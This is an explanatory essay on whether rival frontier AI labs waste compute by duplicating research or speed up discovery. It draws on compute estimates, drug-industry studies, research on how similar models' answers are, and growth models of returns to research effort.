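# Parallel work by rival AI labs: wasted spending or faster discovery

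## The labs, their compute and the comparisons behind the question

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI model is among the most capable of its time. Several such labs train similar models at the same time, largely on the same ideas. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute (computing power) in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some of this money probably pays for the same discovery several times. Rivalry may still bring discoveries sooner than a cheaper arrangement would, and anyone who forecasts AI progress from the industry's compute has to decide how much of that compute to count.

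### The labs

Five labs stand out for how much compute they have. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. It was the first company to bet on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then produce their own. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. It was formed by merging DeepMind, a British lab that Google's parent company bought in 2014, with Google Brain, whose researchers devised the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 and train the Claude models. Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta came late to language models, gave away its Llama series, and now sells access to a series named Muse. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023. It is now part of SpaceX, is called SpaceXAI, and makes the Grok models.

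Most of this history comes from *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024). In September 2023, they had described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 held a clear technical lead. They reported that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking by users.

The leading labs have stayed close since then. In October 2026, a Claude model from Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Claude model, Fable 5.1, behind them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The following month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to the release dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

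More than five labs are working in parallel. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the largest developers based in the United States and leaves out the leading Chinese labs, which have less compute but compete on the quality of their models. Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models. A large stock of chips does not guarantee a leading model, so the five labs with the most compute and the labs at the frontier are groups that overlap but can differ in any given month.

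### How a lab makes a model

A lab begins with experiments. Researchers train small models, or larger ones briefly, and vary the network design, the data mixture and the settings of the learning procedure in turn. They also use compute to generate synthetic training data and to train some full models that the lab never releases. All of this is experiment compute, and its main product is knowledge of which recipe works.

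The final training run then applies the chosen recipe at full scale and produces the model that the lab releases. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, one of the largest known runs at the time, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Final runs get most of the publicity, but they use the smaller part of research compute, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

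Inference means running a model once its training is finished. Each answer to a customer uses inference compute, and so does each task that a lab's own researchers give the model. This internal use makes inference harder to separate from research, because a model that writes code for the next experiment is doing both.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score last year, and a better method now needs only 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A lab can therefore improve its models by buying more chips or by finding better methods. Any number of labs can use the same method once they know it, but two labs cannot both use the same chip in the same hour.

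To compare labs that own different chips, analysts convert each lab's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its rated peak, divides it by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures the rate of computation. One H100 running at its peak for a day would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, but real workloads fall short of the peak.

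### How much compute each lab had

The best public estimates of the labs' compute are Epoch AI's for December 2025. They count the capacity a lab rents or receives from its parent company, regardless of who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

| Lab | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
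| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity as OpenAI estimated it |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | The size of its known data centres |

Epoch AI calculated the intervals by assigning a range to every uncertain input, drawing values from those ranges many times, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. The inputs vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. That figure also fits poorly with reported spending, because the memo puts Anthropic's power capacity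 at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while its cloud bill for the year was about 42% of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the analysts acknowledge that they had to guess how much of the parent company's fleet goes to advertising, recommendations and outside customers. The estimates in the table are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute.

The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working stock at the end of 2025 at about 16 million if chips take one quarter to install after sale, and 12 million if they take two. The five labs would then have used between 38% and 51% of it. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and AI outside language, among other uses.

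All of these figures include inference, which seriously complicates using them to measure duplicated work. Work is duplicated if another lab already has the result, or will have it at the same time, and the work adds no new information. Two labs that run the same experiment may be duplicating work, but labs that serve different customers are not, since if one closed, its customers would presumably take their requests to the other. The relevant compute is therefore the part used for research, and its share differs between labs. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which Epoch AI equates with roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year and $2.7 billion on inference. If its chips were divided in the same proportion, about 700,000 H100-equivalents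 went to research.

The research share at Anthropic has probably risen since. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Epoch AI had published no newer edition of the table by 25 November 2026, and its numbers go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The labs' ranking may also have changed. Anthropic spent more on compute in one quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it has agreed to rent an entire SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents,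 close to half of the SpaceXAI total in the table.

### Waste and speed compared with what

Spending is wasteful only if another arrangement would have produced the same results for less. Calling discovery "faster" also requires a comparison. People who argue about rival labs often have different alternatives in mind, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

One alternative is to give all the labs' chips, staff and budgets to a single organisation, as advocates of a joint national or international effort propose. Total spending would stay the same, and only the organisation of the work would change. A single team would not need to repeat its own experiments, but a wrong decision by its leaders would misdirect everyone.

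Another comparison is with labs that stay separate and spend what they spend now, but share all their findings, including failed experiments. They would no longer unknowingly repeat each other's work, and each would still decide for itself what to try next. The weak point is the assumption that spending would hold up, since a company that must hand each discovery to its rivals has less reason to pay for it.

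A third possibility is an industry with fewer labs and less money. Suppose one of the five gave up frontier research and its owners spent the research budget on something other than AI. Discovery would presumably slow, and the size of the slowdown matters. If research spending fell by a fifth and the rate of discovery by a tenth, each discovery would cost less but arrive later. The industry would save only the research part of the lab's budget, because somebody would still have to serve the customers.

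The last comparison is with the same labs under more secrecy. Spending is again the same, but researchers publish less, change companies less often, and learn less from rivals' products. Each lab then has to rediscover more of what the others know. Compared with this world, the present industry could look economical, even if it looks wasteful beside a single project. A claim that "half of all AI research is wasted" has no definite meaning until its author specifies which of the four comparisons it uses.

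### A small example

Suppose exactly one of two methods solves a problem, and nobody knows which. Testing each method costs $10 million and takes three months, and a lab has the solution only after it has tested the method that works.

A single lab that tests two methods one at a time has an even chance of picking the right one first. If it does, it spends $10 million and finishes in three months; if not, it spends $20 million and finishes in six. On average, the discovery costs $15 million and takes four and a half months. If two labs each test a different method at the same time, they always spend $20 million between them, and one of them has the answer after three months. On average, the discovery costs a third more and arrives six weeks sooner than with one lab.

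Whether the extra $5 million is waste depends on the value of making the discovery six weeks earlier. Provided that an earlier discovery is a good thing at all, the more expensive arrangement is the better buy if each month saved is worth more than about $3.3 million.

The comparison depends on the details of the example. If both labs start with the same method and switch to the other when it fails, they spend $30 million on average and still need four and a half months. That is twice the single lab's cost for no gain in time. If the single lab has $20 million to spend at once, it can run both tests side by side and match the cost and speed of two rivals that start with different methods. Those rivals are faster than a smaller industry, but they do no better than one project with the same money. The example leaves out what separate owners might add, such as a willingness to back a method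 that a single management would have dropped.

### Three separate questions

The question of cost is whether someone could get the same results for less money. The answer would be in dollars or chip-hours per discovery.

The question of speed is whether the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached, would advance faster or slower under another arrangement. The answer is a difference in the dates at which the frontier reaches a given capability. As the example showed, an arrangement can do worse on cost and better on speed. A faster advance is not necessarily better, and people who want AI development to slow down could accept every finding about speed but draw the opposite conclusion about policy.

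Forecasting raises a different problem, because someone who predicts AI progress from compute has to choose which compute to use: the largest training run, one lab's total, or the whole industry's. At the end of 2025, the lab with the highest estimate had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the five labs together had about 6.1 million, and the world had between 12 and 16 million in working order. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI development, projects that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and separately models how much of it the leading companies will use. A forecaster could also try to estimate the effective research input, which is the industry's research effort minus whatever is duplicated or never shared. That estimate would draw on the same facts about duplication as the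 question of cost, but the forecaster would use them to find the quantity whose growth best predicts how capable the next models will be.

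## What counts as duplicated work, and how alike the labs' models are

Work counts as duplicated only if it adds nothing to what the labs collectively know. A lab that repeats a rival's secret experiment learns something, but the industry as a whole does not, so the repeat counts as duplicated. The lab may still have had a good reason to run it, since it had no other way to get the answer.

Only repeats of an experiment count as duplicated work. If two labs each spend $10 million on the same experiment, $10 million of the $20 million is duplicated, because someone had to run the experiment once. This limits the share of work that can be duplicated. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic perhaps 700,000. Even if Anthropic had only repeated OpenAI's experiments, about 44% of the two labs' combined research compute would have been duplicated. The limit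 rises with the number of labs. If five labs of equal size all did the same research, 80% of their combined work would be duplicated.

### Work that resembles duplication

Researchers often repeat an experiment to check it. Suppose a trial run suggests that a new method works, and such suggestions are right 70% of the time. Another lab repeats the test, which gives a positive result 90% of the time if the method works and 20% of the time if it does not. One positive result raises the chance that the method works to 91%, a second raises it to 98%, and a third to 99.5%. The early repeats are worth doing, particularly before a lab commits a large training run to the method. Later repeats add almost nothing, so they count as duplicated work.

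A lab that adapts a known method to its own systems also produces new information, though it is narrow. After reading about a better learning procedure, the lab still has to find the settings that suit its own data, chips and code, and no rival has those settings. If five labs do this, they pay for five searches, where a single organisation would pay for one. Publishing everything would not remove this cost, because the labs' systems would still differ.

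A near-variant is a small change to a method that a rival has already tried. If nobody knows how the change will turn out, testing it yields new information, but probably less than testing a bolder idea would. Evidence for this comes from the drug industry. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that companies developed later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to lead to successful later drugs.

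Finally, every company that sells a model has to pay for security, billing, customer support and a model of its own. These are fixed costs of competing, and customers get a choice of suppliers in return. Much of the cost of a final training run is a fixed cost of this kind, because the lab would need a finished model to sell even if it learned nothing from the run that its rivals didn't already know.

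### Hard cases

Suppose two labs train models with the same amount of compute on different data. Both may learn that a larger run gives a better model, which is duplicated work. Each lab also learns something new about its own data, and this still counts as new if the lab keeps it secret, although other labs then cannot use it. It would therefore be a mistake to count a whole training run as either duplicated or new.

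Rebuilding a known method at a lower cost is easier to classify. Rivals knew that the method worked, but not that it could work at, say, a tenth of the cost. The cheaper version is a new result unless a rival had already found the same savings and kept them secret, which outsiders often can't check.

If two labs run the same experiment, it fails at both, and neither publishes the failure, the later run is duplicated work unless the earlier result was unclear enough to need a check. AI labs have no general duty to report failed experiments, so nobody outside them knows how common this is. Drug companies have to disclose much more about their clinical trials, so researchers can measure how they respond when a rival's trial fails.

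Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects, each involving one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger measured how often companies dropped their own projects within two quarters of news that a rival had abandoned a related one, and compared that rate with the rate for comparable projects without such news.

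In an average quarter, companies dropped 1.2% of their projects. That rate rose by 109% after a rival's project failed if both projects targeted the same disease through the same biological mechanism, and by 17% if they shared only the mechanism. If they shared only the disease, the rate showed no clear change on average, even though the company had one fewer competitor. The rate did not rise before rivals announced their failures. The results also held for young projects that were unlikely to have finished their own trials, which makes it less likely that companies were dropping projects because their own trials had produced similar bad results at the same time.

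Krieger also roughly estimated that if companies had learned nothing from these failures, they would have dropped 129 fewer projects (5.1%) and kept projects running for a total of 1,683 more quarters (3.7%). He put the research money involved at more than $2 billion. The estimate assumes that companies would have started the same projects, and it does not show that they were right to drop the ones they did.

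The saving is small, at under 4%, partly because only about a tenth of the projects had a rival fail with the same disease and mechanism. AI labs may overlap more often if they pursue largely the same ideas. However, a drug company can save money by stopping a trial midway, since half of phase II trials last at least two and a half years. A short AI experiment may end before the lab learns of a rival's failure, and the saving would then go mainly to labs that had not yet started.

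Disclosure can also encourage overlap. Companies appeared more willing to test risky drugs when many rivals were working on the same mechanism, which fits Krieger's theory that they expected to learn from the rivals' results. However, in research on more than 9,000 projects at 15 large drug companies, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, early information about a rival's projects influenced which projects a company chose but was not associated with a higher success rate.

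### How much of a model's performance comes from its lab

If every lab had the same recipe, models with equal compute should perform about equally well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined how far this is true. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

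ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The model's training compute is c, δ_t is the progress that all developers share in period t, ν_j is the advantage of developer j, and ε is the remainder specific to the model. The estimate of β_c was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

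The same equation can express shared progress as a reduction in compute. For models with equal compute, the log-odds rose by 0.69 between the period ending in September 2023 and the one starting in July 2024. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5, so developers in the later period needed about 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score.

This figure depends heavily on small developers. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the published coefficients imply a gain of only about 2.2-fold, and that estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no gain.

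Mertens and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to calculate how much each factor contributes to the differences between models. This method adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much of the variation each one explains when it is added. Separately, they broke down the improvement from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

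| Factor | Share of the differences between models | Contribution to the frontier's improvement, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% for all models, 45% for the major developers | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | 3–10%, depending on the sample | +0.7 |
| Developer ("secret sauce") | 14–34%, depending on the sample | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | 32–47%, depending on the sample | −1.3 |

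The contributions in the last column add up to about 2.5. Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by the standards of OpenAI's other models. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. The paper's claim that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier is based on these two models. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5.

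Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and the developers' own methods contributing about equally. The estimated efficiency advantage over small developers ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Nvidia. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to establish any advantage. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

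The main results come from a single exam. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance, and the shared efficiency gain was 11-fold. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, although the main pattern holds without them. A more serious limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since come to dominate the frontier. The balance between compute and methods may be different for those models.

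These results show that some labs turn compute into performance more efficiently than others, but they do not measure duplicated work. If one lab publishes a discovery and the others use it, they all become more efficient without duplicating work. If five labs secretly make the same discovery in the same month, four of the five efforts are duplicated, yet δ_t could be the same in both cases. The data also cover only the compute used to train released models, so they omit earlier experiments, in which a lab could have repeated a rival's work many times.

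### How alike the models' answers are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

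The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and, in the larger set, shared network designs. Agreeing more often than chance is weak evidence of similarity, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Human test-takers would presumably also agree more often than chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some models had probably seen some of the answers in training, but this does not explain the result, because the average correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions without signs of such leakage.

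Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and, in a 96th prompt, to pick a word. Most models received each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

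Longer answers are harder to compare, so researchers commonly convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how close the lists are. Jiang and colleagues used this method in 2025 to argue that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same question will look similar. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original paper's threshold of 0.8. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

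Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures to compare 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions. On their scale, 1 means that different models' answers are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more similar than randomly paired answers. The answers scored 0.91 on overall meaning, but 0.34 on shared wording and about 0.1 on how they open and close.

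Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues found that individual models became more repetitive from 2024 to 2026, but differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. In Parikh's test, by contrast, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors.

### Why similar answers do not prove duplicated research

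Two labs could do entirely different research and still produce models that both say "oak" when asked to name a tree. Both labs train on large amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same, and both want a model that gives sensible answers. Two accurate models also have to agree on most questions, because both give the correct answer.

An experiment in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) suggests that much of the similarity comes from this early training on text. The researchers took a small open model from Meta that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained it on about a thousand example answers, including 30 metaphors, none of them about time. The model still developed a favourite metaphor for time. When the researchers added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use the comparison and called time a river in 48% of its answers.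 It used the sandwich comparison only after they repeated the example five to seven times. The result may not hold for much larger frontier models.

Parikh's results complicate this explanation. Among the answers given, the models' favourite was the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories, so models are not simply repeating the most frequent word. The open models whose intermediate versions he could test moved most towards the shared answers when developers trained them on example answers.

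Copying can also make models similar, for instance when one lab trains its model on the outputs of another's and so avoids repeating the research. Kim and colleagues found two models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions on which both were wrong, although the companies had announced no direct connection between them. The match suggests a common origin more than identical experiments by two teams.

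Differences between models' answers are equally weak evidence that the labs avoided duplicating work. Two labs could run the same experiments and then train their models to answer in different styles. Measuring duplicated research directly would require the labs' records of what they tried and when, which outsiders don't have.

### The complaint of waste

Critics can make a strong case that parallel work is wasteful even if the models aren't identical. If compute explains most progress at the frontier, several labs are each paying for the same increase in scale and ending up with models of nearly equal ability. Most research compute goes into experiments, and labs have little reason to publish their failures, so other labs may pay to repeat them. Each lab may be acting sensibly on what it knows, but the industry still uses chips, electricity and scarce researchers on work that another lab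 has already done.

The least certain part of this argument is how much work the labs duplicate. One would expect near-equal models if labs duplicate each other's research, but also if they learn quickly from one another. The critics have a stronger case that labs repeat each other's failed experiments, because secrecy makes some repetition almost unavoidable, though its cost is unknown.

Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made a similar complaint at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He said competition among more than a hundred Chinese language models in 2023 had wasted a great deal of resources, especially computing power, and urged companies to concentrate on applications. Baidu had its own model to sell and stood to gain from fewer rivals. Even so, many of those companies were probably spending money to reach results others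 already had.

It is hard to know in advance which companies are unnecessary. DeepSeek was a little-known newcomer in 2023, and by early 2025 its models were among the best in China. A planner who had limited the work to a few established companies could easily have left DeepSeek out.

In July 2025, President Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to build up industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The following month, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned against disorderly competition in AI. Both were mainly concerned about local governments and companies rushing into the same industries. That could leave data centres underused for lack of customers, even if no lab repeats another's research.

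## Why doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery

Outsiders who knew how much work the labs duplicate still could not tell from that figure how much time the labs lose, because extra research effort usually brings a less than proportional gain. Suppose half of the labs' research only repeated what rivals had done, and the labs switched all of that effort to new experiments. Useful research would double, but the frontier would probably advance less than twice as fast.

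Economists describe this with an equation from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Many earlier models predicted that an economy would grow faster if it had more researchers, but Jones argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicted them. Other researchers have since applied versions of the equation to computer chips, crop yields, medicine and AI.

### The Jones equation

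Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the equation for AI research as follows:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the current level of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency as A. R is research effort at a given moment, which for an AI lab combines researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute the lab uses in its own research. The constant δ sets the overall speed.

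The returns exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when effort rises by 1%. Doubling effort multiplies the rate by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1, 1.68 if λ is 0.75, and 1.41 if λ is 0.5. To double its rate of discovery, a lab would need 2.5 times the effort at a λ of 0.75 and four times the effort at 0.5.

The other exponent, 1 − β, describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

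growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold, the same effort produces half the percentage growth it did before. Ideas have become harder to find, meaning that each further percentage gain takes more work.

### Crowding and harder ideas

Crowding and harder ideas both make research less productive. λ measures the effect of crowding, when more people work from the same knowledge at the same time, while β measures how much harder discoveries become over time as researchers use up the easier ones. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI labs have already made, which are removing repeated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. A single, perfectly organised lab would avoid duplicating work, but it too could make each of these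 gains only once.

The long-run evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find comes mainly from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared research effort with productivity growth in the United States. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, effort rose 23-fold while growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold, so growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8. The paper found similar declines in growth per unit of effort within industries and firms. For example, doubling the density of computer chips came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

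Crowding alone cannot easily explain these national figures. If β were 0 and λ were 0.5, a 23-fold rise in effort would have made growth 4.8 times faster. Growth slowed instead, so either ideas became much harder to find or the measured effort had little to do with growth.

### What happens when labs split the effort

Suppose one pooled lab has all the research effort, R, and advances at speed v. Now divide its effort equally among five labs that start with the same knowledge and share nothing afterwards. Each of them has R/5, so it advances at this speed:

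δ × (R/5)^λ × A^(1−β) = 5^(−λ) × v

Because the five labs are identical, the frontier moves at the same speed as each lab. That speed is 20% of the pooled lab's if λ is 1, and 45% if λ is 0.5.

Splitting effort among labs therefore slows research less when diminishing returns are steeper. If λ is low, most of a large lab's effort adds relatively little to its speed, so a smaller lab loses little by not having it. If five equal labs all do the same research, 80% of their work is duplicated whatever the value of λ. But compared with a single lab that has their combined resources, they are 80% slower if λ is 1 and 55% slower if λ is 0.5.

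These percentages apply at the moment of the split. Afterwards, the isolated labs still have easier discoveries ahead of them than the pooled lab would have had, so they regain some of the lost speed. How far they fall behind depends on how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples each year in AI. If it does so both before and after the split, and the pooled lab's knowledge would have kept growing at a steady percentage rate, solving the equation gives the delay in years after t years:

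t − ln[1 + 5^(−λ) × (3^(λt) − 1)] / (λ × ln 3)

| λ | Rate of discovery after doubling effort | Initial speed of five isolated labs, relative to one pooled lab | Delay after one year | Delay after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 20% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 30% | 7 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 45% | 6 months | 13 months |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 67% | 4 months | 9 months |

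The delay eventually approaches about 18 months for every value of λ, though it builds up more slowly when λ is low. Effort that triples every year takes about 18 months to grow fivefold, so each isolated lab ends up roughly where the pooled lab was when that lab had the same effort.

The calculation describes an extreme case in which all five labs progress at exactly the same pace and never learn from each other. The delay would be shorter if one lab got lucky and moved ahead of the average, or if the others could learn what it found instead of rediscovering it.

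### Why λ does not directly measure duplication

Economists often call a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect, and Tadepalli attributes it to parallel projects duplicating each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues define λ more neutrally, as the returns to scale in research effort at one time. Their definition is safer, because returns can diminish even if nobody repeats anyone else's work.

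One reason is that new recruits may be less able than a lab's existing researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) raise this problem in *Estimating Idea Production*, citing Ekerdt and Wu. Suppose a lab doubles its staff from 100 to 200, and the newcomers are 60% as productive as the original researchers. The lab's output rises by 60%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.68, even though no researcher is duplicating another's work.

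If all the labs double their research budgets at once, they bid up salaries and chip prices, so they get less than twice as much research. An analyst who measures effort in dollars without correcting for these price increases will underestimate λ.

Larger groups also need more coordination. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 20 researchers form 190. Some of the added working time goes into meetings, reviews and deciding who can use which chips.

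Other work cannot be divided, because one step has to finish before the next can start. In a year-long project, researchers might spend six months on work that could be shared among more people and six months waiting for training runs whose results determine what to try next. Twice as many researchers would finish the first part in three months, but the waiting would still take six. The project would take nine months instead of 12, so the rate of progress would rise by a third. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.42, again without any duplicated work.

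When a lab splits up, the speed of each new lab depends on why returns diminish. Suppose the lab with 200 researchers divides into two labs, each with the same mix of stronger and weaker staff. Each has half the original ability and, if nothing else limits its returns, works at half the original speed. The formula, with the measured λ of 0.68, would give 62.5% of the original speed, which is too high. It fits better if returns diminish because of coordination or waiting, since a smaller lab has less to coordinate and its training runs don't take longer just because it has fewer people.

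Coordination costs could even favour separate labs. Suppose λ were 0.5 entirely because large organisations are hard to run. Five labs, each with a fifth of the pooled lab's effort, would then each advance at about 45% of its speed. If they made different discoveries and shared them immediately, their combined speed would be about 224% of the pooled lab's. This is an upper limit, because rival companies do not share so freely and may choose the same projects. The same λ can therefore support opposite conclusions about pooling, depending on what causes it. Forecasters may also count duplication twice if they subtract it from the industry's effort and then apply a λ that already includes it.

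### Why steady growth hides λ

The most common way to estimate returns to research does not give λ at all. It uses only two growth rates. If knowledge and effort both grow steadily, the growth rate δ × R^λ × A^(−β) can stay constant only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). This requires

λ × (growth rate of effort) = β × (growth rate of knowledge)

so dividing the growth rate of knowledge by the growth rate of effort gives λ/β. Many different pairs of values fit the same history. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration has algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, which makes the ratio 1. That would be true if λ and β were both 0.5, and equally true if they were both 0.9. Under the first pair, five isolated labs would start at 45% of a pooled lab's speed, and under the second, at 23%.

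Much of the research cited on this subject estimates only the ratio of λ to β. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance divided one growth rate by the other, according to Erdil and colleagues. Bloom and colleagues mostly studied how research productivity changes over time, and their basic equation makes growth proportional to the number of researchers, which amounts to setting λ to 1. On that assumption, they estimated β at about 3.1 for the US economy in the 2020 version of their paper. If λ were 0.5 instead, the same ratio would imply a β of about 1.6.

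Tadepalli assumes that λ lies between 0 and 1 and does not estimate it, because it can be estimated from the data only in combination with other parameters. The paper estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For comparison, it lists a central estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Houlden and a range from 1 to 4 by Eth and Davidson. Because all of these figures are ratios that include β, a value above 1 does not mean that doubling effort would more than double the rate of discovery.

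### Attempts to measure λ separately

To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need periods in which effort and knowledge do not simply rise together. Erdil and colleagues looked for such periods in several datasets. They added random variation to the Jones equation and calculated which values of λ and β fit the data best.

| Subject | Measure of effort | Estimate of λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
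| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Researchers | 1.33 | Standard error 0.82 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests per day | 0.39 | Standard error 0.08 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 90% interval 0.29–6.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 90% interval 0.27–6.65 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 90% interval 0.39–11.31 |
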